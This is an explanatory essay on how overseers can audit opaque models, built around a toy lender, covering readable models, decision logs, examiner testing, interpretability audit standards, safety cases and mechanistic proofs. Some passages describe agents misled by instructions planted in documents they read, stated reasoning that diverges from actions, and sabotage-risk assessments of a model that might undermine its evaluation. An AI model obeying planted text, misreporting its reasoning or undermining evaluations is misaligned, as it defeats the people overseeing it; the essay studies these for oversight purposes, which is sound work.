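A post-hoc explanation of a lender's black-box model would give some applicants a false reason unless it matched the model in every case. If it did match, it would amount to a second model that did the same job, and the lender could use that one instead.

The proposal depends on readable models being accurate enough. Bordt and colleagues provide some evidence in experiments they ran for another purpose. On the diabetes records, the linear model performed about as well on new patients as the random forest did. On the breast cancer data, both kinds of model had similarly low error rates. These are small tables with meaningful columns, the easiest case for readable models, so the results provide little evidence about images or conversation.

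Where a readable model is good enough, it helps an overseer a lot. The official can see that the toy lender awards a point for each year at an address, so the lender can no longer hide that factor by carefully choosing the reference applicants it uses in its letters.

The formula still doesn't determine which reason the applicant should get, because a big enough change to any one of her income, her loans or her time at the address would have got her approved. It also doesn't settle whether the lender may count her address, which depends on the law and on repayment records. A determined lender could also replace years at an address with years at the same bank, and the new formula would be just as readable and would still count against people who had recently arrived in the country.

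Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate than post-hoc explanations, but they knew of no research that had tested readable models where the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. The limits of readable models are better known for engineers and scientists. Reading a model's formula won't reveal a duplicate loan record, and a weight in a readable medical model may reflect the effect of a treatment that the model has no data on.

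### One record and three reports

The lender could instead keep one record of each decision and write a separate report for each reader. The record would contain the applicant's data, the source of each item, the version of the formula, the score, and the name of anyone who approved the refusal.

| Reader | Report drawn from the record |
|---|---|
| Engineer | The whole record, including when each loan entry arrived and from where |
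| Official | The formula, the lender's grounds for each weight, and totals for all refusals |
| Applicant | The data used about her, and the changes that would each have been enough |

Separate reports can become inconsistent, especially if different departments write them. A program could prevent some of this by checking every sentence against the formula before a letter goes out. "With one open loan instead of two, we would have approved you" passes, because 6 − 3 + 1 = 4. "Your loans counted in your favour" fails, because it is true only in comparison with someone who has more loans. The lender could also include a hash in every report, which is a short code calculated from the record that changes if the record does. An authority could then confirm that all three reports came from the same version of the record.

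The official needs the totals to catch a systematic omission, because checking letters one at a time won't reveal it. Suppose three more years at the same address would have reversed 4,000 of 10,000 refusals, but no letter mentions addresses. Even if every letter were true, the official would have a good reason to ask who chose the wording.

Consistent reports can all be wrong. If the record contains a duplicate loan, the error will also appear in the engineer's file, the official's totals and the letter. The applicant is the person most likely to notice it, which is a good reason to show her the data as well as the conclusion.

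A record matters even more when the system is an agent, meaning a language model that plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools such as databases or email, while people check it only occasionally. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey from September, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) list audit trails too poor for a later investigation among the ways such systems fail. They also list stated reasoning that doesn't match the process behind the action. A log of inputs, tool calls and approvals avoids that second problem by not relying on the agent's account of itself. If the toy lender used an agent, its log might look like this:

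| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Agent opens the application and an attached letter from an employer |
| 09:14:05 | Agent requests the credit file |
| 09:14:06 | Agent requests the credit file again after a slow response |
| 09:14:09 | Agent adds up the loans in both copies and gets two |
| 09:14:11 | Agent recommends refusal |
| 09:14:13 | Employee approves the refusal |

An engineer could find the duplicate loan here without looking inside the model, and an overseer would learn that the human review took two seconds. One likely cause of such a quick review is what Syed and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people who must approve a stream of actions stop examining them.

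The employer's letter could also have influenced the recommendation, because language models don't reliably separate instructions from other text they read. In one benchmark that the survey describes, planted instructions succeeded against an agent built on the older model GPT-4 in roughly a quarter of cases. The log contains the letter and shows that the agent opened it before recommending refusal, but it can't show whether the letter changed the recommendation. To find out, the engineer would have to rerun the agent without the letter.

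### Letting the examiner test the model

All of these reports still come from the lender. Bordt and colleagues argue that an overseer with access to the model should ignore the lender's explanations. She must be able to submit her own cases even to check that an explanation has anything to do with the model, and once she can do that, she can test directly for whatever worries her.

Bordt and colleagues consider examiners with two levels of access. An examiner who can only submit cases could still compare approval rates between groups, using a dataset she chose. An examiner who also has the source code and training data could check that nobody had tampered with the explanation software, and could retrain the model with different settings. Bordt and colleagues think a complicated model has no single correct explanation, so neither examiner could identify one.

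In the toy lender example, the examiner might take 10,000 past applications, add three years at the current address to each, and count how many refusals become approvals. The test resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the examiner designed it, and she has no reason to avoid testing the address.

This is a strong argument about examiners, and testing from outside has become cheap. The trouble is that tests can miss rare conditions. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone from one small town whose income falls in a narrow band, which describes one application in 50,000. The chance that 10,000 random test cases include even one of them is

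1 − (1 − 1/50,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

If one did turn up, a single refusal would look unremarkable among thousands. If an explanation pointed to the town, the examiner could settle the question by submitting a few dozen targeted cases. So explanations can help an examiner who has full access, as long as she treats them as leads. Bordt and colleagues say researchers still need to work out which legal questions an examiner can answer by submitting cases.

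Testing also does little for the refused applicant. She has no access to the model, and the examiner's clean test cases would not reveal that her file lists one loan twice. She needs reasons for this one decision, and the law often entitles her to them.

A lender could let a loan applicant do some of the testing an examiner can do, such as through a web page where she changes her own figures and sees the new result. She could then try changes that are realistic for her, without depending on the reason the lender chose to give. But competitors could use the same page to copy the model, and she couldn't learn from the results whether the lender is allowed to consider her address.

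### Standards for claims about a model's internals

Overseers who need evidence from inside a model, for example about whether it recognises a test, depend on researchers because submitting cases can't provide it. Researchers sometimes contradict each other. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made the two accounts impossible to compare.

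Lan and colleagues want the field to agree on what an outside auditor should check. Their examples include:

| What can go wrong | What the auditor should look for |
|---|---|
| The explanation fits only the examples that suggested it | Tests on new and deliberately altered inputs |
| Researchers show only the cases that worked | Results on a random sample, including failures |
| The method would give a similar answer for a model that had learned nothing | The same analysis on a random or scrambled model |
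| Researchers mistake a correlation for a cause | An experiment that changes the component in question |

The check on random models would have exposed the heat maps that barely changed when researchers reset the network, and the large random circuits that all produced the same regulatory statement. It requires few resources, and a company would have little reason to object to it. These checks would work alongside the filing test for circuits, which measures how much a statement depends on the analyst's choices.

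To develop better guidelines, Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers post replications, criticism and failed experiments that would never become papers. They also propose software that traces each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. Suppose a lender says that its model does not use nationality internally. That claim might depend on a probe, and the probe on labelled examples. If somebody later found mistakes in the labels, the software would warn everyone relying on the claim, whereas a published paper would leave the claim unchanged.

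Regulators could not yet adopt any of this. The platform had no users when Lan and colleagues wrote, their guidelines are deliberately general, and they advise against trusting any audit system until people have refined it in practice. They also worry that a study could pass a checklist and seem more rigorous than it is.

Existing standards in medicine and biology suggest that the effort could still be worthwhile. Lan and colleagues point to GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, and to a standard that lists what scientists must report about gene-activity experiments. Standards like these help a reader judge how well the evidence supports a claim, but they don't determine what a regulator should conclude about a product if the claim is true.

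### Safety cases

Safety cases are meant to fill that gap. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of using a system for a given purpose in a given setting are acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal history to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides safety cases into the usual claims, arguments and evidence.

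The toy lender could defend its use of addresses with the same structure, although the harm would be unfair refusals rather than accidents. Suppose the law allows a factor that predicts repayment if no fairer factor would predict it equally well.

- The claim is that the lender may lawfully count years at an address.
- The argument is that the factor improves predictions, and that the lender has tried the fairer alternatives and found them worse.
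- The evidence includes repayment records, the accuracy of formulas without the address, and approval rates for newcomers.

An explanation of the formula shows only that the address counts. The rest of the case supplies the standard and the reason to think the lender meets it. The whole case is therefore much closer to a justification than anything else considered here, although, like the EU's technical documentation, it justifies using the formula but doesn't justify refusing this applicant.

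Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their plans for highly capable models, according to the UK AISI, the British government's institute for AI security. Interpretability is one of several kinds of evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The report argues that current training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous aims, that an assessment found no such aims, and that the model could not have undermined the assessment. METR's review of the report (2026) lists interpretability investigations alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. In the report's table of contents, "exploratory" interpretability investigations have one subsection among many.

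A case with several strands can hold up when one is weak, but it is also hard to judge as a whole. When Anthropic wrote a pilot report of this kind in 2025, METR and an internal team endorsed its risk estimate but had doubts about some of the argument and evidence. They had also seen evidence that the public version left out, so ordinary readers had to rely partly on their endorsement.

Roger Grosse of Anthropic has sketched a safety case that relies mainly on interpretability. Developers would monitor a model for worrying features, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and withdraw it if these became active more than a handful of times. Goldowsky-Dill asks how anyone would find such features. Researchers usually work out what a feature means by looking at examples that activate it, and a safe model would provide hardly any.

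More broadly, Feakins and colleagues criticize most proposed safety cases for advanced AI for arguing that a finished model is safe to release mainly because testers found nothing wrong with it. They say an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case merely serves to approve a decision that someone has already made. They propose starting the case before development and maintaining it until the system leaves service. A developer who identified a hazard before training could then change the training data or method, which is the main way a safety case could help improve a model.

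They also criticise a published case that places evidence directly under a claim, with no argument connecting the two. A company that attached a page of SHAP values to the sentence "our model is fair" would make the same mistake.

### Proofs from a model's mechanism

The most demanding evidence for a safety case would be a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to derive such proofs from explanations of how models work. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had about 8,300 numerical settings, and on average they were right 99.92 per cent of the time. The models gave far more attention to larger numbers and copied whichever number got the most.

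The researchers turned that explanation into a proof by replacing the parts they understood with a simpler calculation and assuming that everything else reduced accuracy as much as it could. The accuracy that remained under that assumption was a guaranteed minimum.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
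| Separate the model into its three main paths | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The last proof takes about a sixteenth of the computation of the one above it, but its guarantee is 25 points lower. Most of the loss comes from small unexplained errors. These errors largely cancel out in the real models, but the researchers couldn't explain why, so the proof had to assume that they all combined in the worst way. In some of the proofs that take less computation, the guarantee fell almost to zero.

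This kind of evidence has an unusual advantage for an overseer, which is that a company gains nothing from a flattering but false explanation. A less faithful explanation generally gives a weaker guarantee, and any guarantee it does give is true no matter who wrote the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers could use the method to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism. *BlockCert* (2025) applies a related idea to mechanisms extracted from language models, attaching certificates that a small program can check automatically.

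In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) studied circuits in small image classifiers. The usual methods check that a circuit agrees with the full model on sample images. Hadad and colleagues used a verification program to prove that it also agrees on every slightly altered version of those images. Circuits found by the usual methods passed this stricter check only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, which is good evidence that sampling misses disagreements. Their own circuits always passed and were only slightly larger, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find on average, compared with a fraction of a second for the usual methods.

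*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) gives a way to prove that a particular opening text makes a single-layer transformer ignore anything added after it, up to a certain length.

The largest example uses a model about the size of GPT-2 small. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) verified a three-connection circuit that chooses a single or double mark to close a quotation. On each of 1,280 fixed prompts, the circuit followed a simple written rule, ignored irrelevant changes, and gave the same answer when its internal values shifted slightly. Each connection was necessary for some of the prompts.

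However, Somani had changed the model from its original trained form, replacing components that are hard to reason about and installing a short readable program in place of some attention heads. He writes that "we must build the object we can verify". The changes to the components raised the model's prediction loss modestly, from 3.13 to 3.21. On a nearly identical task with brackets, he could get an exact circuit only by keeping all 144 heads.

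One of his failures shows that a model may not rely on its readable parts. After he installed programs in a much smaller model, ordinary retraining restored the right answers by bypassing the programs. An overseer who read the programs would have understood them but learned nothing about how the model now worked.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, published in August 2026, reports that methods based on proof and verification still work only on small models. As one way forward, Gross and colleagues suggested giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has since tried something similar. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs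 through it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method did better than sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, where an examiner's tests are weakest.

They also used the estimates to train one small network to imitate another. But the networks they analysed had random settings and received random numbers as input. To use the method on a lender's model, someone would first have to describe mathematically what loan applications look like. Nobody knows how to do that for conversations with a chatbot.

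### The case for a single account

These proposals could all be temporary workarounds. If researchers produced a faithful and complete account of a large model, an engineer could use it to trace a fault, a developer to see which tendencies training had produced, a scientist to find out what the model had learned, and a lender to extract the few facts an applicant needs. These readers would differ only in how they needed the account presented, much as an architect, a fire inspector and a buyer can all work from the same drawings of a building.

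*Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) fits the hope that one method can serve every purpose. It argues that developers should treat interpretability as a design principle rather than an extra diagnostic tool, because methods that alter a model's internals can reveal causes where LIME and SHAP offer only correlations. A better account of causes would help everyone by ending many disputes about which explanation is faithful and making it much harder for a provider to invent a convenient one.

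But the toy lender already has a faithful and complete account of its model, and somebody still has to choose what to leave out when telling the applicant. The account doesn't contain a rule for making that choice. Shortening can also weaken what can be guaranteed. In the experiment with four numbers, using the whole explanation reduced the guarantee from 95 per cent to 70, even though the models were tiny. An engineer could work with a 70 per cent guarantee, but it would not satisfy a regulator who required 90.

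The account would also describe only the model. A lender or doctor could use it to identify exactly what to investigate, but would need evidence about borrowers or patients to find the answer.

The table compares what each proposal could do for the four purposes.

| Proposal | Finding faults | Improving training | Scientific discovery | Justifying decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable models | Strong on small tables of data, because anyone can recompute an output | Strong on the same data, because developers can see and change each weight | Limited, because a weight may reflect a correlated cause | Partial, because every factor is visible but its legitimacy is not |
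| One record, separate reports | Strong, because an engineer can retrace each step | Limited, because it reveals repeated failures but not how the model learned them | Weak, because it describes decisions and not the world | Strong for explaining one case, but the factors need outside evidence |
| Direct testing | Strong for common faults, weak for rare ones that random cases miss | Useful for comparing versions, but it doesn't locate the cause in the data | Limited, because the answers concern only the model | Strong for an examiner, but an applicant gets no reasons |
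| Auditing standards | Some help, because they remove false leads that an engineer could also test herself | Some help, because tests on new data show whether an improvement lasts | Useful, because replications expose results that depend on one method | Useful to overseers weighing a claim, but of no direct use to an applicant |
| Safety cases | Limited, because they organise evidence about hazards that someone has already thought of | Useful if they begin before training, when developers can still change the method | Weak, because their subject is whether a system is acceptable | Strong for approving a system, because they include a standard, but not for one decision |
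| Proofs from mechanism | Limited, because a weak guarantee doesn't locate the fault | Promising but early, because estimates from settings have trained only small networks | Limited so far, because the proofs have mostly confirmed known mechanisms | Strong in principle, because nobody has to trust the provider, but only for small or rebuilt models |
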